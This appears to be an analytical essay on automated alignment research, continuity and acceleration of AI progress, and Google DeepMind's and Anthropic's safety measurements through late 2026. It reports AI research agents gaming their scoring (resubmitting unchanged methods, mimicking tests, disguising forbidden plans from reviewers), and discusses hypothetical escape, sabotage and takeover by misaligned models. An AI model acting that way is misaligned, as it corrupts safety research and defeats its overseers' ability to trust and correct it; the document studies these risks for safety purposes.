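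Two human researchers worked on this for seven days and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then raised that to 97% in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The copies worked far more hours than the people, so the result does not show that they were better researchers per hour. The models used in the experiment were also tiny, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production.

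A broader follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. For each attempt, an agent described its method, then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

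On all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Gains did not generalise when agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of a variety of tests.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by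 luck. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues came close to actual bootstrapping. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

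This is encouraging, but the agent was optimising for the same audit used to score it, and the audit covered only the ten known problems. The two models are also just two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, about seven weeks' progress at the recent rate, so the trial provides no evidence about a successor that is far more capable than its overseer. Approximate continuity makes such small steps possible, as long as developers align a new model at each one.

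Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents built training data to mimic a test or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but these agents were not trying very hard to escape detection.

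### Safety and capabilities compared

None of these experiments tests whether AI speeds up safety and capabilities research at similar rates. A test would have to give the same agents and budget to comparable problems of both kinds. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace, but the study behind it measures only safety research.

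Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could make many attempts because each took half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If every test took two days, the five agents would have finished five attempts instead of 150. Capabilities research has slow experiments too, but Chen and colleagues expect useful feedback to be easier to get there.

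Chen and colleagues found that human ideas did not help, but their agents started with benchmarks that people had already chosen and validated. Their finding is therefore compatible with *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied AI agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Current research agents were also poor at locating reward hacks, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. That is a serious weakness in a safety researcher, whose job includes noticing reward hacks by other models.

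*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even honest agents could mislead a company. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so mistakes can go unnoticed and lead to a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Shared mistakes make this worse. Suppose a company relies on five studies, each with a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If copies of one model with the same blind spot carried out all five, that chance could be close to one in ten.

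## What outside readers objected to, and the authors' replies

Few outsiders wrote about the paper at length, and most who did discussed only continuity. The two assumptions come up together mainly in interviews with the authors. In July 2025, Daniel Filan interviewed one author, Samuel Albanie, for AXRP (2025), a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. Filan spent almost eleven minutes on continuity and acceleration, which he treated as a single topic, and about two minutes each on "no human ceiling" and "uncertain timelines".

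Shah gave the other interview to Rob Wiblin in December 2025, and a reader later posted the transcript on a forum as *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*. Introducing the paper, Wiblin said he was surprised that it hadn't received much attention, because he thought Google DeepMind might well be the company that builds AGI.

### Jumps seen from outside a laboratory

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI safety, reviewed the paper soon after it came out in *On Google's Safety Plan*. He praised Google DeepMind for publishing its approach and stating its assumptions. He agreed that current methods would probably continue, though with less confidence than the authors, and strongly agreed that AI progress won't stop at human level, that timelines are uncertain and that AI might speed up its own development. He would not rely on the assumption of continuous progress, which he called "scary as all hell", though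 he gave some weight to the arguments for it based on other technologies and on competition.

Mowshowitz cited GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as jumps, at least as seen from outside. He expected more jumps, especially once AI began to improve itself, and expected them to affect society far more than the earlier ones had. So he doubted continuity partly because he believed in acceleration, a connection few other critics made.

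One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that such steps fit the paper's definition. The author added that continuous progress can still be very fast, and that the team could be wrong about jumps.

Both sides accept that each GPT release was much better than the last, and Mowshowitz had already limited his claim to how things looked from outside. They disagree mainly about whether to call that continuous. A reader of Jan's *Continuity Assumptions*, an older forum post, had pointed out that nobody builds an AI for every point along a curve. The reader said the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was plainly discrete, so arguments about continuity are really about how big the steps are. Mowshowitz likewise described himself and the authors as "talking price". He wanted to know how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption, and the paper gives no figures.

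The critic's forecast about self-improving AI raises a factual disagreement that the author's reply did not address. In the interview, Shah said that even an intelligence explosion would be fairly smooth relative to inputs, but his evidence comes from a period when people did nearly all the research.

The developer also gets warning only if dangerous capabilities appear in its own models. Mowshowitz pointed to this as a sixth assumption, which Shah and colleagues state outside their main list. They acknowledge that danger might instead come from combining several components that are each easy to reproduce. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, because a bad actor could rebuild it without them.

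### Better tools and more researchers

Shah gave his fullest account of how the loop might start in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, where he addressed people who expect it sooner than he does. He notes that economic growth has stayed near 3% a year for a long time, and thinks anyone who predicts a break in such a steady trend should say what is different about AI.

His own answer comes from growth theory, and in particular from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Technology improves faster when there is already more of it, and also when there are more people to have ideas, since everyone can copy an idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology also fed more people. If the population *P* rises in proportion to technology *A*, then

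d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A* · *P* ∝ *A*²

This is hyperbolic growth, as in the hypothetical laboratory whose inputs took twelve months to double the first time. Around 1800 or 1900, people began to spend their gains on better lives instead of more children. That broke the second link, and growth became exponential instead. AI that has its own ideas could restore the link, because a company can spend its gains on more copies of the AI.

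On this account, an AI that writes code very well does not start an explosion, because coding is only one part of AI research. Shah compared such an AI to the software that replaced hand-drawn circuit diagrams. He guessed that chip designers are probably ten times as productive as they were two decades ago, yet chips have kept improving along the same straight line, and even keeping to that line took exponentially more people. So he doesn't count a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity as a sign of an explosion.

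The comparison leaves out how quickly the gain arrives. A tenfold rise in productivity over twenty years is about 12% a year, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could plausibly cancel that out. If AI brought the same rise in two years, productivity would more than triple each year, and the trend would be much less likely to stay straight. Better tools would then have caused a burst of progress, even if it never became a self-sustaining loop.

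### Continuity as part of a safety case

Another reader of Mowshowitz's review thought continuity was reasonably likely to hold, but not likely enough for a company to assume it in a safety case. The reader who had started that discussion agreed, having earlier called the assumption rather convenient for Google DeepMind.

This objection is hard to answer because risks add up over many models. Suppose a company is 90% sure that its next model will not make a dangerous jump. If the same odds apply independently to each of the next ten models, the chance that none of them makes such a jump is only 35%. If the company is 99% sure about each model, the chance rises to 90%, which is still not very reassuring when one failure could do severe harm. Acceleration could fit the ten models into one year instead of five, though it would not change these percentages.

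Google DeepMind already uses the assumption in this way when it relies on a recent test of an earlier model instead of testing the next one. The comment therefore applies to the company's current practice as well as its distant plans.

The same reader, however, defended the assumption of continuity on grounds that don't quite fit it. The reader compared it to the view that AI software cannot set off a singularity by itself, and cited an essay in which Epoch AI argues that most of AI's value will come from broad automation rather than research. That argument counts against accelerating improvement but doesn't support continuity. The paper tries to plan for an intelligence explosion, and a reader who confuses the two ideas will think it rules one out.

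### Smooth capabilities and sudden behaviour

Mowshowitz also objected that a model's behaviour can change abruptly even when its abilities improve smoothly. Once a model passes some threshold, a strategy that used to be useless starts to work, and the model may switch to it. The risk can therefore grow gradually for years before all the damage happens at once.

Suppose a misaligned model would try to escape only if it had at least a 90% chance of success, and four successive versions have chances of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Anyone watching for escape attempts would see none from the first three versions, then one from the fourth that would probably succeed. Testing each version's ability to escape would have revealed the steady rise, provided the models did their best on the test.

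Shah accepts much of this. He told Wiblin that an AI might behave well until it had the power to take over, so safety techniques developed on models without that power have to work on models that have it. He also said that the good behaviour of current models reassures him very little, because people can still follow what those models are doing. He is optimistic partly because he believes researchers can do early work on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee a system that reasons better than they do.

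A reader of *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* asked why Shah is comforted by gradual progress if current models are too limited to teach us much about aligning future ones. The reader said the systems that matter might think in a fundamentally different way, which would make today's alignment work largely irrelevant. Another reader replied by quoting Shah, who said his team looks ahead over some period, prepares for the problems it expects, and considers slowing down or pausing if it is not ready.

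That reply explains what the team would do if it saw trouble coming, but doesn't establish that trouble will be visible in time. That depends on whether dangerous traits first appear in weak and clumsy forms. Continuity makes this more likely for abilities such as deception, but it is much weaker evidence about a model's goals, which Shah himself thinks could change considerably from one version to the next.

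### Deferred risks and the alarm button

Shah and colleagues use the assumption of continuous progress to justify leaving more speculative risks for later. Mowshowitz replied that even a risk that arrives when expected can come too fast for anyone who waited to work on it. He suspected that the authors were already wrong to think goal drift was far off. He liked the idea of academics taking on the slower research, but doubted that universities had the speed or resources to do it.

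Shah argues that nobody can list every problem in advance. In the interview, he gave an example from anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. He said a perfectly aligned AI could rightly reach different beliefs from a human on some of these questions, because the answer depends on who is asking. People might therefore be wrong to hand such research even to a well-aligned AI. In his view, this problem might matter before superintelligence arrives, but it would be absurd to require a solution today.

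He said that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. How much progress that covers depends on the speed of progress. If inputs double every six months, five years contains ten doublings. If they double every month, it contains sixty, and the team would reach the tenth in ten months. With a horizon fixed in years, the team would therefore either have to plan for more progress than it could or be prepared for much less than it thought.

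Mowshowitz did not object to planning mainly for smooth progress, but he also wanted a rougher plan in case a Google DeepMind experiment produced a huge jump without warning. As he read it, the existing plan was to push a big red alarm button, and the company still had to decide who could push it, when they should and what would happen next. He wanted firm commitments beforehand because there would be strong pressure not to push it.

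Shah opposes firm commitments in general, partly because the best course of action changes. He told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, many people wanted to train models on more alignment research so that the models would be better at helping with it. Many now prefer to filter it out of the training data, in case a model learns to imitate a malicious AI or finds out how its developers plan to catch it. He also thinks companies can always go back on a commitment, and pointed out that Anthropic had softened the wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

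His example works well against promises about research methods but is weaker against the kind Mowshowitz had in mind, because a new finding about training data would not make a rule about who may halt a training run obsolete. The second argument applies to both kinds of promise, since a company that can rewrite its policy can also rewrite that rule.

### Help from AI in safety research

Mowshowitz read the plan as essentially bootstrapping, with future AI doing people's "alignment homework". He recalled that alignment researchers on his forum had once wanted to avoid giving AI this task more than any other, because it requires very good alignment and a deep understanding of almost everything. He thought people had returned to the idea for lack of other options, and that the task was no easier than before.

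He was especially doubtful about amplified oversight. He thought that having two evenly matched models look for flaws in each other's work was a much lower standard than the paper's own. He expected the method to fail at some level of capability and thought the disagreement was about which level.

He also proposed a test that needs no superhuman AI. People who have never learned to program would judge the quality of AI-written code, with AI help but no other resources. If they couldn't, there would be little reason to expect experts to judge an AI as far ahead of them as this one is ahead of the novices. Researchers could vary the gap by choosing people with more or less skill. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had already tried something similar using weak AI models as judges, with mixed results, but Mowshowitz's version would use human judges, as the method is supposed to.

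Shah told Wiblin that he expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as capabilities research. He has in mind alignment work in which researchers look at what is going wrong now, forecast what will go wrong over the next year or so, and apply ordinary machine-learning research to those problems. He thinks this work closely resembles capabilities research, and that the differences will shrink as AI approaches full automation. He therefore sees little need to prepare now for automated alignment research.

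This addresses how much alignment research AI could produce, but Mowshowitz was worried about whether people could trust the results. AI could run ten times as many alignment experiments without giving people a reliable way to tell which conclusions were true.

Shah and colleagues suggest filtering training data to remove text that predicts AI will be hard to align, because a model might act out the prediction. They concede that this could make the model worse at alignment research just when that research needs to keep up with accelerating AI progress, and suggest training a separate, more closely guarded version to do it. Mowshowitz worried that a clever model would notice the gap in its knowledge. He preferred models that know about alignment failures and can help people avoid them.

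### Leadership's willingness to pay

The reader who called continuity convenient also had a broader complaint about AI companies' safety plans. The reader did not doubt the authors' good faith, but noticed that such plans never seem to recommend anything much at odds with racing ahead. The reader expected a company to ignore or amend any published plan that got in the way of building the most capable model. On this view, safety is limited by what the company's leaders are willing to give up, so a better plan from the safety team would change little.

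Someone replied that an official document can be useful because it lets governments take seriously ideas they might otherwise dismiss as science fiction. The first reader accepted this but still wanted to know whether the document described what the company would do.

Shah said in the interview that his team has no veto over such a decision. If he thought a model was unsafe, he would tell his manager, Anca Dragan, who also co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agreed, she would recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule them. Shah rejected the idea that a safety team should need power over the rest of its company, and saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

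He also suggested that outsiders should think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. A Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a safety change can interfere with any of the others, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time.

Shah said that AI should speed up safety research along with capabilities research as long as the company is "willing to spend compute on it". The company's leadership would have to make that decision when every chip used for safety research could instead be speeding up work on the next model.

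Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company was keeping its word. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, Mowshowitz criticised its safety report for leaving out awkward information. Google DeepMind had relied partly on a test whose scores it did not publish to rule out a dangerous level of hacking ability. Shah replied that the test was sound enough to support the decision, but that the team was still changing it and, if it had published the scores, would have had to explain in the next report why the results weren't comparable.

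Mowshowitz also thought the bar for calling a model dangerous seemed to rise about as fast as the models improved. Shah said the team had learned from each model what to test for, and admitted that outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts. Faster progress would make this worse, since the tests would change more often and leave fewer comparable results. He again proposed independent auditors, who could examine the evidence.

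### A plan or an approach

In 2026, a reader commenting on another of Mowshowitz's posts argued that the paper was not a plan. A plan, the reader wrote, would list the main things that could go wrong and what to do about each. The paper has a section on amplified oversight but doesn't estimate how likely that research is to fail, or to succeed too late. It also doesn't explain what Google DeepMind would do in either case, what the rest of the world should do, or whether it would be too late by then to aim for a pause.

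The Google DeepMind researcher who replied agreed with this reading and almost never calls the paper a plan. The researcher had originally cited it only to rebut the claim that the company's plan is to have AI do its alignment homework. But the researcher also thought that people in AI safety demand more of a "plan" than other people do. The Baruch Plan, for example, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, probably had no long section on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked.

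The reader checked and found that it didn't, but argued that it hardly needed one, since everybody could see that failure would mean a return to the nuclear arms race. By contrast, the reader said, nobody outside Google DeepMind could say what would happen if amplified oversight fell short. The reader asked how, without knowing that, society could decide whether to let the company go ahead.

They were again arguing partly about a word, and they more or less agreed on it. The objection about missing contingency plans is substantive. Shah gave one such plan in his interview with Wiblin, saying that the company will probably rely on control, the paper's second line of defence, in the medium term to argue that Gemini is safe to use in-house. Bootstrapping would still lack a substitute for amplified oversight.

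He also discussed a pause, but didn't answer this reader's question about timing. He thinks the main obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree that AI would take over, and that good evidence would do the most to change this. His strategy is to check whether each next step in scale is safe. He thinks the next step is safe and later ones probably will be too, but that if a check ever found one unsafe, the evidence would strengthen the case for stopping.

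If progress is continuous, that evidence should arrive before the danger does, and how long before depends on the speed of progress. A warning at the edge of the sixfold safety buffer of May 2024 would leave more than fifteen months to agree on a pause if effective compute doubles every six months, and about eleven weeks if it doubles every month.

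## Google DeepMind's own measurements, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind uses its Frontier Safety Framework to watch for the feedback loop. It published the framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times, with version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 that September and version 3.1 in April 2026. In 2024 the company asked what a model could do for AI research if people used it widely. It now also asks whether its own progress has sped up.

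### The acceleration and automation thresholds

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind sets two Critical Capability Levels for machine-learning research:

- **Acceleration level 1:** people have used the model to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" as the result.
- **Automation level 1:** the model can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

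Historical rates are measured per year, so the acceleration level concerns calendar time. A model could reach it even if capabilities kept rising smoothly relative to inputs. The 2024 version covered models that could accelerate research, and gave a tripling of algorithmic progress as an example. The current version gives no figure and describes acceleration that has already happened, so the loop may be well under way by the time a model reaches this level. Any warning has to come from alert thresholds, which are lower marks that Google DeepMind sets so that it notices a model approaching a CCL before the next full assessment.

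The automation level, by contrast, has become easier to reach. In 2024 it required full automation at a fraction of the cost of human labour, and now it requires only rough cost parity, which should come sooner. A model could still be able to fully automate AI research for a while before it reached the threshold, because it would not qualify until its cost fell to roughly that of human labour. Rohin Shah expects the first AI able to automate AI research to cost more than the people it replaces.

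Replacing people with AI at equal cost does not speed up research, because the same budget buys the same amount of it. Research accelerates if AI becomes cheaper than people, or if the company buys far more AI labour than it could have hired in people. Good tools might also speed up a laboratory in which people still run every project. A model could therefore reach either level without the other, though Google DeepMind expects models to reach both together.

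On a security scale from the research institute RAND, Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for models that could accelerate AI research and the stricter level 4 for models that could automate it. The company reasons that acceleration will probably come from models built into a laboratory's working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would gain less. Weights that could automate research by themselves would let anyone with enough chips quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities. But Google DeepMind thinks level 4 is useful only if the whole industry adopts it, and it allows itself a lower level if its security matches what rivals give similar models.

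For most dangers, a company has to assume that outsiders will try harder than its own testers did to draw out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind does not expect this for AI research, since few groups put more effort into using models for it. It therefore accepts its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside tests of the model.

### When the company tests

In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 sets no fixed interval. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version is so much more capable that the old safety argument might no longer hold. It may test more often, or lower its alert thresholds, if progress seems too fast for the safety buffer.

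That is sensible for a hacking tool, which does most of its damage after release. It suits research automation less well, because a laboratory would first use such a model internally. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0, which partly addressed this problem by extending safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. In these reviews, staff have to argue in detail that they have made the risks manageable. Critics of the 2024 version had asked for a similar change.

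Under version 3.1, a model that reaches either research CCL needs approval for external use and for "high-risk" internal use. Further development does not require those deployment safeguards, so Google DeepMind could keep training the model or its successor. Letting the model run much of that work would presumably count as high-risk, but the company itself decides which internal uses are high-risk. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment and lack of external accountability.

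### Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes four main threats from automated AI research. One is that AI progress speeds up until human oversight and governance can't respond in time. The others are that malicious groups find it easier to build dangerous AI, that companies come to depend on AI systems for research which those systems might quietly subvert, and that a large lead in automation destabilises relations between countries or concentrates economic power.

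In April, Shah and colleagues had concluded from their two assumptions that progress could be smooth but still too fast for people. By November, this danger was an official reason for a threshold. Google DeepMind did not try to quantify the danger, explaining that the threats were too abstract and new and that there was no historical data to build a model from. It set the CCLs at the point where its researchers judged that extra safeguards would be needed.

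To find out how close Gemini 3 Pro was, the company used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. Google DeepMind left out two tasks that need internet access. The model had sixteen two-hour attempts at each of the other five, or 32 hours per task. For most tasks, only the best attempt counted. This favors the model, because if each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of producing a good result, the chance that at least one of sixteen does is 81%. It is also fairly realistic, since a laboratory can run many attempts and keep the best. Google DeepMind averaged the attempts in the Scaling Law Experiment, where the agent can't see its score and so can't pick the best one.

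Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest. Its overall score was still far below the alert threshold.

From this, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached neither CCL. The inference is direct for automation, because a model that can't do these short tasks can't replace a research team. It is weaker for acceleration. The company argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that scores badly even there is unlikely to speed up research as a whole. But a coding assistant might save researchers a lot of time without being able to finish a research task alone. The argument also doesn't work in reverse for a model with high scores, since success on a few short tasks would be little evidence that research as a whole had accelerated.

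Outside testers looked at a related danger, that a scheming model would sabotage research on its successors. Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models but could not consistently carry it out when it took several steps. The testers thought the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through such sabotage while Google DeepMind used it internally.

### *From AGI to ASI* and the lack of precedent

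Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider what might happen after AI reaches human level. Three of the 14 authors, Shane Legg, Samuel Albanie and Allan Dafoe, also worked on the April 2025 paper. *From AGI to ASI* defines superintelligence (ASI) roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people. It discusses four routes to ASI: recursive improvement, more computing power, a new paradigm, and large groups of AI agents working together.

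They start from the growth of effective compute. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. At that rate, the sixfold rise specified in the 2024 testing plan takes a little over nine months.

The effect of exponential growth in effective compute on capabilities depends on how much capability each increase in compute adds. Capabilities rise linearly over time if each equal gain needs ten times more effective compute, and exponentially if they grow in proportion to it. Genewein and colleagues think the actual rate could be anywhere between these two, and that recursive improvement could make growth faster than exponential, in principle hyperbolic.

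They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, even if companies stop increasing their investment. A model could therefore reach the automation threshold by becoming cheaper, without becoming more capable. For example, if an AI system can already do everything a research team does but at 16 times the cost, two years of fourfold reductions would bring its cost level with the team's, a change that a test of ability alone would not detect.

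Genewein and colleagues say they are unsure how far a loop would go. Growth in real systems meets limits well before it becomes infinite, and the curve flattens into an S shape. They write that automation of AI research "has only just begun" and that nobody knows where those limits lie.

This is in slight tension with the 2025 paper, in which Shah and colleagues use history to argue that jumps are rare. Both groups can be right, because the record of past technologies is evidence of how capability responds to effort, not of how fast automated effort will grow. But if Google DeepMind won't model the harms of automated research because it lacks historical data, it should be equally careful about applying base rates from human research to automated research.

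Genewein and colleagues offer some support from within AI for the assumption of continuous progress. They attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements adding up, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. They also doubt that human-level AI would change society in one great step, and think a series of large changes may be more accurate.

They advise measuring over time how much AI research is being done by machines and whether that work is feeding back into progress. They call this a relatively modest measure that could do disproportionate good.

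### Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's safety work on its new top model on 13 October 2026. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) includes an overall assessment of the risks from automated research. The assessment found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

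"End-to-end" refers to the whole path from an idea to a better model, rather than any one step. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, the company's coding agent, made an important part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. That part must have taken up only about a twentieth of training time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of ordinary progress.

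The main evidence on the overall speed of progress is Google DeepMind's General Capability Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score to track the company's models over time. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

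According to Faisal, AI now produces more than 75% of the company's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Decrypt reported that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. If both percentages describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of them involved both heavy AI input and a person.

The share of code changes that were AI-heavy doubled in five months, but Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration overall. Either writing code was not what held research back, or the effects had not yet reached finished models. Both are plausible, since a large training run takes months and researchers have to wait for results however fast they write the code.

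Google DeepMind still places Argon below both research critical capability levels (CCLs), according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. FutureSearch describes the company as well short of its alert thresholds for machine-learning research and estimates about a 31% chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027.

### A steady trend and one high score

The index is a test of acceleration, because Google DeepMind plots it against time. How good a test depends on how much the scores scatter. Suppose an index normally gains one point a month, and individual models land up to two points above or below the trend for ordinary reasons. AI then begins to speed up progress:

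| Speed of progress | Extra points after three months | Months until the extra gain reaches two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times normal | 0.75 | 8 |
| 1.5 times normal | 1.5 | 4 |
| Twice normal | 3 | 2 |
| Three times normal | 6 | 1 |

With these numbers, progress could run 25% faster for most of a year before anyone could detect it. A finding of no significant acceleration is therefore much stronger evidence against a large, lasting speed-up than against a small or recent one. If acceleration had just begun, the first sign would be a model that scored above the trend, as Argon did. One such model isn't enough to establish acceleration, because an unusually large training run would also produce a score above the trend.

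How steady progress is also depends on the index's scale. A straight line means slow progress if each point stands for the same absolute gain in ability, and exponential progress if each point multiplies ability by the same amount. Benchmarks don't show which is right. A change in slope is still informative if the company keeps the same mix of tests.

Testing approximate continuity requires plotting capability against inputs instead of time. Suppose an index gains 12 points each year while effective compute grows tenfold, which is about 3.6 points for each doubling of compute. A model trained with twice the effective compute expected for its date would score 3.6 points above the trend over time, but exactly on the trend relative to inputs. If it scored ten points above the trend over time, the extra compute would leave more than six points unexplained, which would be some evidence against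 continuity.

Google DeepMind's explanation of Argon is of this kind. The company argues that more inputs produced more capability, which is what Shah and colleagues predicted in 2025. To check this, an outsider would need to know how much extra computing power went into Argon and how many points that should have added. "Organisational investment" is even harder to check because it has no standard unit and could mean more researchers or better-run teams. A forecast made before training would have been much stronger evidence.

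Independent scores fit the compute explanation fairly well. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an index score of 53 for the model, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of similar rank. Argon was Google's first proprietary model in over seven months in a class above its smaller, cheaper Flash models, but Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41. Nearly half of the 23-point gain had therefore appeared first in a smaller model, and some of the remaining 12 points probably come from Argon's size. Artificial Analysis also found that Argon writes about 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored the same. Some of Argon's ability may therefore come from the computing it does while answering.

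AI research could still have contributed. Cheaper experiments and better-tuned training would also raise a model's score, and their effects would be hard to separate from those of extra chips.

### Kavukcuoglu's interview, November 2026

On 29 November, less than seven weeks after the Argon announcement, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Here the term means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

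As Faisal points out, "recursive self-improvement" was the newspaper's summary, not a direct quotation, and the interview included no figure for how much AI had helped. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would never completely give up human oversight of the process. Earlier that month, on a company podcast, he had said that AI agents controlled only a portion of the computing power for training the next Gemini and that people still chose the direction.

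He credited AI with faster releases as well as better models. Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November. But release dates are a poor measure of research speed, because a company can bring out several versions of one advance close together. The four models differ in how they trade speed against depth, and Argon had already gone to selected users by the end of September.

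His statement and the Argon findings can both be true, because AI can do a large part of the work without speeding up overall progress. Suppose a laboratory's index rose 12 points last year through human research alone. This year the remaining problems are harder, so people alone would add only eight points, and AI adds another four. AI is a major factor, since it accounts for a third of the year's progress, but the index still rises by the same 12 points. Shah had made a similar argument about chip design.

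The accounts conflict if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI explains why recent models did *better* than the trend, because Google DeepMind had attributed Argon's extra points to computing power and organisational investment. AI may have contributed to those points as well, or its effect may have grown with the three models that followed. But a few weeks is very little time for a real change in the speed of research to show up.

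The safety assessment is better evidence about acceleration than the interview because it addresses that question directly and draws on measurements, while the interview offers a general impression. Kavukcuoglu also has commercial reasons to stress the benefits. Faisal reports that Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure this year, and that investors worried by the cost had taken about half a trillion dollars off its value in one day the month before. Google DeepMind has a conflict of interest in the safety assessment too, though a less obvious one. If it found that a model had substantially accelerated AI progress, the model would have reached the company's own CCL, and the company would have to justify wider use of the model and consider much tighter security.

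AI could also do most of the imaginary laboratory's research without meeting either threshold. Its share could rise from a third to two-thirds, then to nine-tenths, while harder problems kept the index on its previous trend. The model would not meet the definition of acceleration, because progress would not have sped up from historical rates. It also would not meet the definition of automation as long as every team still needed at least one person. Yet the company would depend heavily on AI researchers, and any that were misaligned would have many chances to subvert the work, one of the four threats that Google DeepMind named in November 2025.

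## November 2026: evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. About three weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in its own research.

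### METR's access and estimate

METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It had scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

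The main public measurement of acceleration at Anthropic uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

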